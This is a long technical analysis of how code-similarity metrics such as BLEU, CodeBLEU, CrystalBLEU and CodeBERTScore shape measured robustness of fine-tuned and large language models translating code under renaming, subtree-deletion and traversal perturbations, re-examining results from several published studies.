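String comparison does not measure what a program does or which of its characters matter. In the running example, replacing `a > b` with `a >= b` is harmless, because the method can return either number when they are equal. Edit similarity is 97.9 for both this change and the harmful change to `a < b`. A positional score is 70.8 for the correct version and 97.9 for the incorrect one, because the correct version's extra character shifts every character after it.

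Treating certain words specially does not solve this problem. *In Line with Context* also reports an identifier score, which compares the sets of variable, function and interface names in the candidate and the reference. The wrong-variable candidate uses the same names as the reference, so it scores 100. The correct candidate with different variable names shares only one name in three with the reference and scores 33.

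Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested this weakness on a larger scale. They edited short Python programs in ways that either preserved behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or altered it, such as swapping `+` for `-`. They also paired programs with unrelated ones. A useful similarity score should rank the behaviour-preserving pairs first. They measured this with average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 42 for a random one, since 1,860 of the 4,415 test pairs preserve behaviour. BLEU reached 48.46, ROUGE-L 48.48, CodeBLEU 50.65 and chrF 55.25.

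The ranking is probably far from random, although these figures look only slightly better than chance. Maveli and colleagues drew five unrelated programs for each original. If they did so for all 341 test functions, about two-thirds of the behaviour-altering pairs are unrelated code, which text scores should easily place last. A score that ranked every small harmful edit first, then every harmless edit and then the unrelated code would have an average precision of about 47, and the results for BLEU and ROUGE-L are close to that. Maveli and colleagues chose harmful edits that change very little text, so the test is harder than scoring ordinary model output, but robustness tests often involve such edits.

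### Four scores for the same outputs

An early experiment shows how the choice among these scores changes a robustness result. In *Can NMT Understand Me?*, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) trained a model to turn English descriptions into assembly code, the low-level language of processor instructions. They then altered all 305 test descriptions in three ways, each applied separately: replacing some words with synonyms, removing action words (such as "store" in "Store the shellcode pointer in the ESI register"), and removing words tied to the programming language (such as "register").

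They scored the outputs with BLEU, exact match, edit similarity and an LCS score. They also judged by hand whether each output did what the original description asked, which amounts to a fixed reference. The brackets show relative drops calculated from their results:

| Descriptions | BLEU | Exact match | Edit similarity | Subsequence | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17.39 | 19.67 | 62.48 | 64.70 | 22.95 |
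| Synonyms | 16.03 (8%) | 18.11 (8%) | 59.53 (5%) | 62.66 (3%) | 18.36 (20%) |
| No action words | 13.45 (23%) | 13.11 (33%) | 53.19 (15%) | 56.08 (13%) | 14.75 (36%) |
| No language words | 13.09 (25%) | 16.39 (17%) | 56.09 (10%) | 58.48 (10%) | 20.98 (9%) |

Removing action words lowered exact match by a third but the subsequence score by only 13% for the same outputs. It was the most damaging alteration according to three of the four scores and the human judgements, but BLEU fell most when language words were removed.

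The human judgements disagree with all four automatic scores about the other two alterations. Using synonyms appears the mildest alteration by every automatic score, but it reduced the number of correct outputs from 70 to 56, a statistically significant drop. Removing language words reduced the number only to 64, which was not a statistically significant drop. Part of the explanation is that only 50 of the outputs produced without language words were exact matches, so at least 14 of the 64 correct outputs lost credit for differing from their references.

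Liguori and colleagues define the LCS score as a comparison between the model's outputs before and after the description is altered. However, they also report a score of 64.70 for the unaltered descriptions, where the two outputs would be identical and score 100. The published scores therefore probably compare each output with the reference, as the other metrics do.

The experiment tested one small model of a type that researchers have since abandoned for this work, and its inputs were English sentences instead of code. Many of the outputs were very short. An instruction such as `push eax` has only two tokens, so BLEU has no four-token sequence to match, which may be why exact match is higher than BLEU on the unaltered descriptions. The sizes of these drops are therefore a poor guide to how much scores would drop for current models translating whole functions.

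## Why the same outputs can show different drops

In the experiment by Liguori and colleagues, exact match sometimes dropped much more than the subsequence score for the same outputs. This gap can mean that one metric detects damage the other misses, but it can also come from arithmetic. The size of a drop depends on the score a metric gives to bad code, the reference it compares with and how evaluators average the results.

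### Unrelated code scores above zero

This C# method has nothing to do with finding the larger of two numbers:

```csharp
int Area(int w, int h) { return w * h; }
```

Ten of the output's 16 tokens match the `Max` reference, and all ten are keywords or punctuation. With Microsoft's smoothing, its BLEU score is 8.06, barely below the 8.65 of a correct translation with a new function name and new variable names. Its CodeBLEU score with equal weights is 50.41. The output and the reference have the same kind of header and both return a value calculated from their parameters, so seven of the reference's 11 subtrees and four of its six data-flow items match.

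The average score that a metric gives to unrelated code in the same language is its floor, f. If q is the quality of the output on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple model of the score is

S = f + (1 − f)q

Suppose an attack halves the quality of a model's output, from 0.8 to 0.4. If the metric's floor (the score for unrelated code) is 0, the score also falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a relative drop of 50%. If the floor is 0.4, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.64, a relative drop of 27%. The absolute drop also shrinks, from 0.4 to 0.24. Even if the attack reduced the output to unrelated code, the score under the second metric would fall only to 0.4, a relative drop of about 55%. A smaller drop under a metric with a high floor is therefore not by itself evidence of robustness.

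### CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and distinguishability

Eghbali and Pradel (2022) designed *CrystalBLEU* to lower BLEU's floor. They observe that unrelated programs share many n-grams because programming languages are verbose and follow conventions. The evaluator in the *CrystalBLEU* code repository counts every sequence of one to four tokens in a large body of code, then ignores the k most frequent sequences when it computes BLEU. If those sequences included the keywords and punctuation in the `Area` method, none of the method's remaining tokens would match the reference, and its score without smoothing would be 0.

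CrystalBLEU scores depend on k, the number of most common n-grams the metric ignores. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write driving simulations, follows Eghbali and Pradel's advice to use 500 and gives 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. Naik used 50 for Python. Even so, CrystalBLEU's median score was 0, and 48% of the comparisons between two models' outputs ended in a tie. An output that scores 0 before an attack cannot score lower afterward, so low initial scores can also hide damage.

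*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes a metric that uses a neural network trained on code to turn each token of the candidate and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding code. For each candidate token, the metric finds the reference token with the most similar vector. Precision is the average of these best similarities, and recall is the same calculation starting from the reference tokens. `math.sqrt(x)` therefore gets some credit against `x ** 0.5`, although the two share almost no tokens. The lowest scores are also high, because the similarities lie in a narrow range and each token counts only with its best match.

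Eghbali and Pradel's measure of how well a metric separates related from unrelated code is called distinguishability:

d = (average score of equivalent pairs) / (average score of non-equivalent pairs)

Zhou and colleagues computed it for Java and C++ programs from a coding competition site, counting two programs as equivalent if they solve the same problem. Dristi and Dwyer computed it for Python in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025), using 100 equivalent and 100 unrelated pairs and repeating the procedure ten times. They also included CodeScore, a language model trained to estimate from a program's text how it would perform when run.

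| Metric | d, Java | d, C++ | d, Python | Equivalent pairs, Python | Unrelated pairs, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 | – | – | – |
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 | 2.97 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 | 8.60 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| CodeBERTScore | 9.56 | 9.13 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| CodeScore | – | – | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Judging by the Java column, unrelated programs scored 69% as high as equivalent ones on CodeBLEU, but only 42% as high on BLEU. Adding structure to BLEU raised the relative score of unrelated programs, so CodeBLEU should drop less even when the outputs are equally damaged.

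The Python scores show how large the effect can be. Suppose quality is measured on a scale where 0 matches a metric's average score for unrelated code and 1 matches its average score for equivalent code. If an attack halved quality from 0.8 to 0.4, CrystalBLEU would fall by 42%, CodeBLEU by 30%, CodeScore by 10% and CodeBERTScore by 8%.

Naik's results for real models show a similar pattern, although they compare two models rather than one model before and after an attack. GPT-4 solved 66.5% of the HumanEval tasks and CodeLLaMA-13B solved 1.8%, which is 97% fewer. CodeLLaMA's score was 90% lower than GPT-4's on BLEU and 80% lower on CodeBLEU, but only 18% lower on CodeBERTScore.

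CodeBERTScore's reported distinguishability is 9.56 for Java and 1.25 for Python, and these figures are very unlikely to come from the same calculation. Zhou and colleagues report that unrelated Java code scores 0.78 on average. An ordinary CodeBERTScore cannot exceed 1, so its distinguishability for Java could be at most 1/0.78, or 1.28. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rescaled version that subtracts the average for unrelated code, and the 9.56 probably comes from that. Rescaling moves this average close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio. Comparing 9.56 with CrystalBLEU's 5.96 is therefore not a fair way to judge which metric separates Java programs better, because CrystalBLEU's scores had no such average subtracted.

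Zhou and colleagues themselves distrust distinguishability, because they could push it to 120,000 by raising every CodeBERTScore to a high power, without changing how any two programs rank. They recommend judging metrics by their rankings instead. Relative drops have the same weakness. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is a drop of 11%, but raising both scores to the tenth power makes it a drop of 69%.

Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, followed the ranking approach with 2,282 labelled pairs of Java programs. They estimated the chance that a metric scores a random plagiarised pair above a random honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. CrystalBLEU scored highest of the individual metrics, at 0.850, and CodeBLEU reached 0.837. CodeBERTScore gave more than 0.99 to plagiarised and honest pairs alike, yet its ranking figures on the three datasets were between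 0.59 and 0.75, so it still partly separated the two groups through differences too small to notice in an average. The honest pairs solve the same tasks as the plagiarised ones, so these results don't show that unrelated programs would also score that high. CodeBERTScore also cuts off programs after 512 tokens, which affected many of the longer ones.

### Subtracting the floor

The obvious correction is to measure the drop against the part of the clean score that lies above the floor. With S₀ for the clean score and S₁ for the attacked score,

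floor-corrected drop = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₀ − f)

In the earlier example this is (0.88 − 0.64) / (0.88 − 0.4), or 50%, which matches the loss of quality. The correction also works if correct code scores less than 1 on average, as it did in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment. If correct code averages c, the score is f + (c − f)q, and the factor (c − f) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

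Zhou and colleagues in effect make the same correction by rescaling each score S to (S − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random unrelated pairs. This rescaling changes the relative drop in a robustness test, although they call it cosmetic because it preserves rankings. If a Java model's CodeBERTScore fell from 0.95 to 0.89, the relative drop would be 6% before rescaling and 35% after it.

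The weakness of this correction is that it depends on an estimate of f, the floor. In the example above, a floor of 0.3 would give a corrected drop of 41% and a floor of 0.5 would give 63%. The right value varies with the language and the dataset. Zhou and colleagues found 0.78 for Java and 0.76 for C++, and Dristi and Dwyer found 0.71 for Python. For CodeBLEU, the `Area` method scored 50, partly because short functions with similar headers have little room to differ, while Dristi and Dwyer's unrelated programs averaged 17. Boilerplate also matters. On one dataset in Ebrahim and Joy's study, CrystalBLEU's ranking figure was 0.770 with the template code that contestants paste into their programs and 0.887 without it.

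Random code may not be the right floor for every task. A translator that failed completely might copy its input. In the running example, copying the Java method unchanged gives a BLEU score of 90.36, because only `max` differs from the reference's `Max`. A model that returned nothing would score 0, which is below the floor and would give a corrected drop of more than 100%.

Even with the correction, these metrics still measure similarity rather than correctness. Dristi and Dwyer replaced their unrelated pairs with near-copies, made by small changes that left no test input with the right output. These wrong programs scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four metrics, higher than correct programs that were written differently, and every distinguishability value fell below 1. CrystalBLEU's fell the most, from 8.60 to 0.40. Maveli and colleagues tested small edits, some harmful and some harmless,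 and also found no advantage for the newer metrics. Average precision was 48.35 for CrystalBLEU and 47.45 for CodeBERTScore, compared with 48.46 for BLEU. If an attack makes a model produce plausible code with one wrong operator, the score stays near the top of its range, and subtracting the floor barely helps.

### Faithful output and the fixed reference

A floor makes damage look smaller, while a fixed reference can produce a drop where the model has made no mistake, as with the renamed method in section 2. The table shows how far a model's scores would fall from 100 if it translated two altered versions of `max` literally, the one renamed `sum` and the one without its `return` line:

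| Metric | Renamed method | Deleted line |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 100% |
| BLEU | 10% | 60% |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 3% | 65% |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 1% | 70% |
| Edit similarity | 6% | 47% |
| Subsequence | 5% | 29% |

A faithful model's score drops most under exact match in both cases. For renaming, it drops least under CodeBLEU. The drop under Soft-EM could be nearly as large as under exact match if Soft-EM compares outputs position by position and the new name has a different length.

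CodeBLEU penalizes the deletion more than BLEU does, because the empty method matches only six of the reference's 11 subtrees and its data-flow match is 0. But CodeBLEU penalizes renaming less than BLEU does, so which metric shows the larger drop depends on what the attack changes.

A different metric could, in principle, solve the renaming problem. A score that ignored all names would give the faithful translation 100, but it would also give 100 to a model that renamed methods for no reason, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

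When code has been deleted from the input, changing the metric can't separate faithful outputs from failures. The output `int Max(int a, int b) { }` is faithful if the input had an empty body and a serious failure if the input was complete. BLEU, CodeBLEU, exact match and Soft-EM compare the candidate with the reference and ignore the input, so they must give the same score in both cases. Dropping the brevity penalty and dividing by the candidate's length would raise the score equally in both. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to change the reference or look at the input.

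A fixed reference can reverse a comparison. Suppose a test set consists entirely of methods like the renamed example. Model A always uses the new name, and its BLEU drops by 10%. Model B writes `Max` half the time, either because the body suggests it or because the original code was in its training data, and its BLEU drops by only 5%. By this measure B is twice as robust, although A always kept the new name, as a translator should.

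Naik measured how replacing variable names with generic ones affects CodeBERTScore, using Python programs written by ten models. Renaming variables only in the candidates lowered the average score from 0.879 to 0.847, and renaming them only in the references lowered it to 0.842. Renaming them in both raised the score to 0.904, because programs that had used different names now shared a common set. A test that adapted its references in this way could therefore report a negative drop.

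Naik considered CodeBERTScore robust to renaming, partly because the scores before and after had a rank correlation of about 0.95. That correlation is reasonable support for using the metric to rank outputs, but it is less reassuring for measuring drops. The fall from 0.879 to 0.847 is about 4% of the original score, but about 19% if we first subtract Dristi and Dwyer's Python floor of 0.71 from both scores. The 19% is only a rough figure because that floor comes from other programs.

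### Averages and low clean scores

Evaluators can calculate an average relative drop in two ways. Suppose a test set has two functions. One function's score falls from 90 to 81, a drop of 10%, and the other's falls from 10 to 2, a drop of 80%. The mean of the two relative drops is 45%. If the evaluator averages the scores first, the average falls from 50 to 41.5, a drop of 17%.

Neither calculation is wrong. The relative drop of the means is itself a weighted average of the individual drops, in which each function's weight is its share of the total clean score:

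relative drop of means = Σ wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ = S₀ᵢ / ΣS₀

Here the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the function that the model translated badly from the start has little effect on the result. The mean of relative drops weights both functions equally, so small changes in low scores can dominate it.

Averaging the relative drops of individual outputs fails when a clean score is zero, because the drop is then undefined. This is a serious problem for exact match, which scores each output either 0 or 1. Suppose a model gets four of ten functions exactly right. After an attack, two of those four are still right and one that was wrong has become right. The total falls from four to three, a drop of 25%. Averaging the individual drops leaves out the six functions that started at zero and gives a drop of 50%.

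The same difference appears when a study averages over models. It disappears when the study averages over several attacks on one model with one test set, because the clean score is the same for every attack.

Low clean scores also limit how far a model can fall. These three models take the same test, scored by a metric with a floor of 20:

| Model | Clean score | Attacked score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Floor-corrected drop |
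|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 22% | 29% |
| Q | 40 | 29 | 11 points | 28% | 55% |
| R | 30 | 24 | 6 points | 20% | 60% |

As in the example in section 1, absolute and relative drops rank P and Q differently. R is the most robust by both measures but the least robust once the floor is subtracted, because its clean score was only ten points above the floor and it lost six of them. However, the closer the clean score is to the floor, the more a small change in the attacked score affects the corrected drop. If R's attacked score were two points higher, its corrected drop would be 40% instead of 60%, whereas the same change for P would lower its corrected drop only from 29% to 26%.

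A model can have a low clean score because it writes worse code, or only because its style differs from the reference. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU scores of large language models in their translation test to a lack of training on the dataset, which would leave the models less familiar with its conventions. Style alone can also change the relative drop. Suppose incorrect outputs score a floor of 0.2, and an attack cuts the share of correct outputs from 80% to 40% for each of two models. The first model's correct outputs match the references and score 1, while the second's differ in style and score 0.5. The first model's score falls from 0.84 to 0.52, a relative drop of 38%, and the second's falls from 0.44 to 0.32, a relative drop of 27%. The second model appears more robust only because its correct outputs differ in style from the references.

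## Structural attacks on Java and C# translation, scored in several ways

Chen and colleagues published the first results for the four structural attacks in 2023, scoring translation with BLEU and exact match. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues ran six large language models on the same perturbed data and added CodeBLEU and Soft-EM. They concluded that language models are more robust than BLEU alone suggests. Their BLEU table supports part of that conclusion, but also shows how much the measured robustness depends on clean scores, references and averaging.

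### Four fine-tuned models in 2023

Chen and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on 10,300 function pairs from CodeXGLUE. They tested each model on another 1,000 pairs, translating Java to C# and C# to Java. The scores below are averages of the two directions, and the relative drops in brackets are calculated from these averages.

| Model | Score | Clean | Renamed | Subtree | BFS | DFS |
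|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | BLEU | 76.61 | 73.53 (4%) | 42.54 (44%) | 15.83 (79%) | 9.33 (88%) |
| | Exact match | 59.10 | 57.50 (3%) | 26.30 (55%) | 15.40 (74%) | 6.25 (89%) |
| PLBART | BLEU | 80.69 | 60.05 (26%) | 10.53 (87%) | 1.76 (98%) | 3.36 (96%) |
| | Exact match | 64.80 | 34.15 (47%) | 6.85 (89%) | 0.10 (99.8%) | 0.35 (99.5%) |
| CodeT5 | BLEU | 81.95 | 78.08 (5%) | 47.69 (42%) | 11.94 (85%) | 8.70 (89%) |
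| | Exact match | 66.45 | 61.80 (7%) | 31.85 (52%) | 12.95 (81%) | 0.75 (99%) |
| UniXcoder | BLEU | 76.59 | 72.26 (6%) | 37.59 (51%) | 23.84 (69%) | 25.47 (67%) |
| | Exact match | 63.45 | 60.75 (4%) | 25.90 (59%) | 23.75 (63%) | 24.95 (61%) |

The drops in BLEU and exact match differ most for PLBART on renamed functions. Its BLEU score fell by about a quarter, from 80.69 to 60.05, while its exact match score fell by almost half, from 64.80 to 34.15. Under the same attack, CodeT5 lost less than UniXcoder by BLEU but more by exact match, so their ranking depends on the score.

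All four models lost a larger share of their exact match score than of their BLEU score under the subtree attack. Under BFS, three of the four lost a smaller share of exact match than of BLEU, even though exact match is the stricter score.

Empty outputs probably explain much of this. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where exact match had dropped to nearly zero and found that a model given perturbed code could return an empty string. An empty string and a slightly wrong translation cost the same under exact match, but empty strings do much more damage to a BLEU score calculated over the whole test set, because they trigger the brevity penalty. The separate results for GraphCodeBERT under BFS show how far apart the two scores can move:

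| Direction | BLEU | Relative drop | Exact match | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 80.58 → 24.39 | 70% | 59.40 → 8.80 | 85% |
| C# to Java | 72.64 → 7.27 | 90% | 58.80 → 22.00 | 63% |

The model is much less robust when translating into Java than into C# if scored by BLEU, but the reverse is true if scored by exact match. The averages in the first table, 79% and 74%, don't show this difference.

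A BLEU score of 7.27 alongside 22% exact matches must have been computed over the whole corpus, with outputs that are far too short in total. If BLEU were averaged over separate functions, the exact matches alone would bring it to about 22. Over the whole corpus, outputs with 27.6% of the references' total length would have a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 1/0.276), or about 0.073, which would limit BLEU to about 7.3 even if every token the model wrote was right.

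Chen and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of original and perturbed inputs (adversarial training), and the empty outputs disappeared. PLBART's BLEU score for C# to Java under the subtree attack rose from 1.24 to 54.84. Most of its original collapse therefore came from how the model reacted to unfamiliar input rather than from information missing in the damaged code.

They report substantial improvement for every translation model after this training. That is true of the averaged BLEU scores, but by exact match the defence made GraphCodeBERT worse at translating C# to Java under BFS. Its exact match score fell from 22.00 to 1.00, while its BLEU score rose slightly, from 7.27 to 10.02. The retrained model presumably wrote more code but got far less of it exactly right.

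The results are also less clear than Chen and colleagues' summary, which says that BFS typically does more damage than DFS. In translation, each traversal does more damage to two of the four models, and the average score after attack is lower for DFS than for BFS on both BLEU (11.72 against 13.34) and exact match (8.1 against 13.1). In summarisation, all four models had lower overall scores under DFS.

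### Whether the references stayed fixed

When functions were renamed, GraphCodeBERT kept 97% of its exact match score, UniXcoder 96% and CodeT5 93%. These scores are hard to reconcile with a reference left unchanged, because a faithful translation would use the new function name and so could not match it exactly.

At least three explanations are possible. The test references may have received the new names too. The attack may have left many of the test functions unchanged, for example because the script did not find their names. Or the models may have restored the original names from clues elsewhere in the code, such as a return type that contains the same words.

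The third explanation surely covers some functions, but it would have to cover nearly all the ones that the models had translated perfectly before. The results after adversarial training make it even less plausible. CodeT5's BLEU score on renamed functions rose to 82.12, just above its clean score of 81.95, and its exact match score returned to 66.2, against 66.45 on clean inputs. This recovery suggests that most of the renamed inputs still contained or implied the names needed for the translation, because training can teach a model to rely less on names but can't supply ones that are missing from the input.

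Chen and colleagues state that the expected output y stays unchanged when they construct examples for adversarial training, but they do not explicitly say the same of the translation tests. The README in their code repository, nchen909's *CodeRobustness*, gives the location of the attack scripts but does not mention the references. It is therefore unclear from the public documentation whether the references in the translation tests were also left unchanged, and anyone reusing the data would need to compare the names in the perturbed inputs and the references before interpreting a drop.

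In a printed example, the subtree attack removed `this.functionName` from the left side of an assignment in a Java constructor, leaving `= functionName;`. The model (unidentified in the example) filled the gap in its C# output with `_functionName`, a reasonable guess. It also shortened the constructor's name from `NotImplementedFunctionException` to `FunctionException`, although the full name was still in the input.

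The word `public` is also missing from that example, which makes two separate deletions, but the published algorithm removes the contents of only one node. The attack also put spaces around punctuation in the rest of the constructor. A fine-tuned model may react to unfamiliar spacing, so some of the measured damage could come from formatting. A control that parses the code and writes it out again with nothing deleted would show how much.

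### Six large language models

Wu and colleagues asked whether large language models would do better than these fine-tuned models. They took 200 of the 1,000 test items and ran six models on the clean and perturbed versions:

- Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google
- GPT-4o and o3, from OpenAI
- Llama 4 Scout, from Meta
- Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba

The experimenters class Gemini, o3 and Qwen3 as reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Claude can also do this, but they left its thinking mode off. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0 for every model except o3, which does not support that setting.

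Each model received five kinds of prompt. The direct prompt only asked for a translation. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step, and another asked it to explain the code before translating it. The last two included one and four worked examples, respectively. None of the prompts warned that the input might be scrambled or incomplete, even when the method was written backwards.

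The table reproduces their average BLEU scores, with relative drops calculated from these scores in brackets. The last row is the average for the four fine-tuned models.

| Model | Clean | BFS | DFS | Subtree | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.92 | 8.85 (69%) | 12.11 (58%) | 15.44 (47%) | 25.89 (10%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.92 | 13.28 (54%) | 12.97 (55%) | 17.25 (40%) | 23.81 (18%) |
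| GPT-4o | 28.51 | 10.17 (64%) | 7.97 (72%) | 17.30 (39%) | 23.64 (17%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.68 | 7.66 (61%) | 7.07 (64%) | 12.25 (38%) | 15.81 (20%) |
| o3 | 16.79 | 8.98 (47%) | 10.94 (35%) | 9.51 (43%) | 11.91 (29%) |
| Qwen3 | 20.19 | 10.90 (46%) | 12.60 (38%) | 14.87 (26%) | 15.45 (23%) |
| Fine-tuned average | 78.96 | 13.34 (83%) | 11.72 (85%) | 34.59 (56%) | 70.98 (10%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude from this half of their study that language models resist BFS, DFS and subtree attacks better than fine-tuned models do, but resist renaming less well. They also conclude that language models appear more robust when scored with CodeBLEU or Soft-EM than with BLEU, especially under renaming, and that reasoning models are among the most resistant to structural attacks.

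The paper's text reports that the language models' scores drop by 46–72% under the BFS attack, 34–72% under DFS and 26–51% under the subtree attack, while its table gives 46–69%, 35–72% and 26–47%. The differences are small and do not affect the conclusions. The figures in the text may be averages of the drops for each prompt rather than drops in the average score, a distinction that matters more in another of the paper's results.

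### How much of the contrast comes from clean scores

Under BFS, the fine-tuned average falls 83%, from 78.96 to 13.34, while Gemini falls 54%, from 28.92 to 13.28, so their scores after the attack are nearly equal. The fine-tuned models and the language models differ mainly in their scores before the attack. No language model has a higher attacked score than the fine-tuned average under BFS, and only three do under DFS, by at most 1.25 points.

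Under the subtree attack, the fine-tuned models score 34.59 on average, which is twice the best language model's attacked score and higher than any language model's score on clean code. A fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for output that resembles these references, even when the input has been attacked.

The gap in relative drops also depends on BLEU's floor for this dataset, which nobody has reported. With a floor of 0, Claude's drop under BFS is 69%, compared with an average of 83% for the fine-tuned models. With a floor of 5 points, the corrected drops are 84% and 89%. With a floor of 7, they are 92% and 91%, and Llama 4's is 95%. A floor of 7 is plausible because the unrelated `Area` method scored 8.06 against the `Max` reference. Gemini, o3 and Qwen3 have clearly smaller drops than the fine-tuned average at all three floors, and their drops are between 70% and 80% at a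 floor of 7. The evidence that language models in general resist BFS better is therefore weaker than the evidence that those three do.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low clean scores to a lack of training on the dataset, which is plausible. A model fine-tuned on 10,300 pairs from the same projects learns which C# type replaces which Java type, where the developers added a modifier and how they spelled names. Worked examples in a prompt can convey only a little of this. Tokenisation may also contribute, but Wu and colleagues do not give a rule for it in their description of the metrics.

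o3's clean BLEU score of 17 is the lowest in the table, but it probably doesn't mean that o3 translates poorly. In the test-based half of the same study, o3 passed the tests on 89% of translations from Java to Python and 82% from Python to Java. Those results cover different programs and a different language pair, so they don't measure how many of its C# translations were correct, but they make it unlikely that o3 was the worst translator of the six.

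*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on clean code. Across five programming languages, it tested 11 techniques, including three general-purpose language models, methods built on language models and earlier models such as CodeT5+. The language models and the methods built on them were generally better at producing code that compiled and passed tests, but the methods' advantage was smaller under CodeBLEU. If a similarity score understates the quality of language models' translations of clean code, a robustness test that uses that score starts from a misleading baseline.

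### A comparison across two studies

The scores in the fine-tuned row come from the 2023 paper and equal the four models' average over all 1,000 items and both directions. The language models were tested on 200 items, and Wu and colleagues give no separate scores for the fine-tuned models on those items. The comparison with the fine-tuned models also uses only BLEU, although the 2023 paper reports exact match scores for the same outputs.

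PLBART has a large influence on the average over the four fine-tuned models. It lost 87% of its BLEU score under the subtree attack, while the other three lost between 42% and 51%. Without PLBART, the attack lowers the fine-tuned average from 78.38 to 42.61, a 46% drop, which is within the language models' range of 26–47%.

The results also overlap under the traversal attacks. UniXcoder's 69% drop under BFS matches Claude's, and its 67% drop under DFS is smaller than GPT-4o's 72%. It still scores 23.84 under BFS and 25.47 under DFS, far above every language model. Language models are more robust to these attacks on average, but not in every pairwise comparison.

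The direction of translation matters even more for the subtree attack. Averaged over the four fine-tuned models, the drop was 42% from Java to C# and 71% from C# to Java. The 56% figure combines the two directions. Wu and colleagues do not split their language-model scores by direction, so readers cannot compare those models with the fine-tuned ones in the same direction. If most of the 200 items went from Java to C#, the right comparison would be 42%, and Claude and o3 would have larger drops than the fine-tuned models.

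Small differences between individual models also mean little with 200 items and no published confidence intervals. The broad pattern for BFS and DFS is unlikely to be sampling noise, because the language models' drops are mostly 15 to 50 points below the fine-tuned average. A fairer test would run all ten models on the same items, in the same translation direction, with one scoring script.

### Who resists renaming better?

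Renaming functions lowers the scores of fine-tuned models by an average of 10.1% in relative terms, and those of language models by 10% to 29%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards structural mapping in fine-tuned models. Claude is an exception among the language models, with a drop of 10.5%, close to the fine-tuned average.

The result reverses when drops are measured in absolute points. The fine-tuned models lost 7.98 points on average, while the language models lost between 3.03 and 5.11. This comparison also depends on PLBART. Without it, the fine-tuned models lost 3.76 points on average, or 5%, which is a smaller relative drop than the language models had and about the same absolute drop.

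It is unclear whether the reference translations kept the old names or received the new ones, and this matters more than either calculation. If they kept the old names, part of the language models' 10–29% drop is a penalty for translating the new names faithfully. If they received the new names, a faithful model would lose nothing, and the drop would mean that the false name had changed other parts of the translation or that the model had ignored the name it was given. A model that noticed that a method called `sum` returns a maximum, and corrected the name, would gain points if the references kept the old names and lose points if they received the new ones.

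Wu and colleagues took the perturbations from the released dataset, so their results have the same uncertainty. They recommend normalising identifiers before translation to defend against renaming. If most of the drop came from fixed references, normalisation might improve a model's score without improving its translations.

### What CodeBLEU and Soft-EM add

Wu and colleagues chart the relative drops in CodeBLEU and Soft-EM for the six language models. In their reading, the models look more robust under both metrics than under BLEU, especially for renamed functions, where BLEU "exaggerates differences". They conclude that robustness evaluations should use several metrics.

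The recommendation is sound, but the smaller drops are weak evidence that the models are more robust. Even a faithful translation of a renamed method loses less under CodeBLEU than under BLEU, and it can also lose less under a character-level score. For the traversals, a higher minimum score could also make the drops smaller.

Comparing the metrics can still help show what kind of errors a model made. If its BLEU score fell by 20% on renamed functions and its CodeBLEU score barely moved, the false name probably led the model to change other names but leave the structure intact. To confirm this, an evaluator would need the scores for CodeBLEU's four components, and the chart gives only the combined score. A drop in data-flow match would indicate that the model had changed how the method computes its result, while a drop in only the two token components would suggest changes in spelling.

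There is no equivalent chart for the fine-tuned models, so the main comparison is incomplete. The drop in CodeBLEU might be smaller for them as well, and they could keep or even extend their advantage under renaming. Checking this would require rescoring the outputs of GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, which would take little compute if the outputs still exist.

The nearest available figures come from the attack by Jha and Reddy, who measured translation between Java and C# in CodeBLEU with the original references. Their attack changed fewer than three tokens per function on average. CodeT5's score fell from 73.99 to 61.72, or 17%, and CodeBERT's from 71.16 to 54.14, or 24%. Two older attacks designed for English text lowered CodeT5's score by 8% and 15%. Small changes can therefore lower a fine-tuned model's CodeBLEU considerably, but these figures can't replace the missing ones,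 because searching for the most damaging tokens is a different test from choosing a new name at random.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (2025) compared several language models on unaltered programs, with Java and C# among the language pairs, and found that the models ranked in the same order under BLEU and CodeBLEU. Metrics that give the same ranking on clean code can still differ on which model an attack hurts most.

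### Reasoning models and the test-based results

The claim about reasoning models holds up well for the BFS and DFS traversals, where Gemini, o3 and Qwen3 had the three smallest drops. Under the subtree attack, Qwen3 had the smallest drop but o3 had the second largest. Under renaming, o3 and Qwen3 had the two largest drops.

The low clean scores of o3 and Qwen3 can make their relative drops look small, but they don't fully explain the results. Llama 4's clean score of 19.68 is close to Qwen3's 20.19, yet Llama 4 lost 61% under BFS and 64% under DFS, while Qwen3 lost 46% and 38%.

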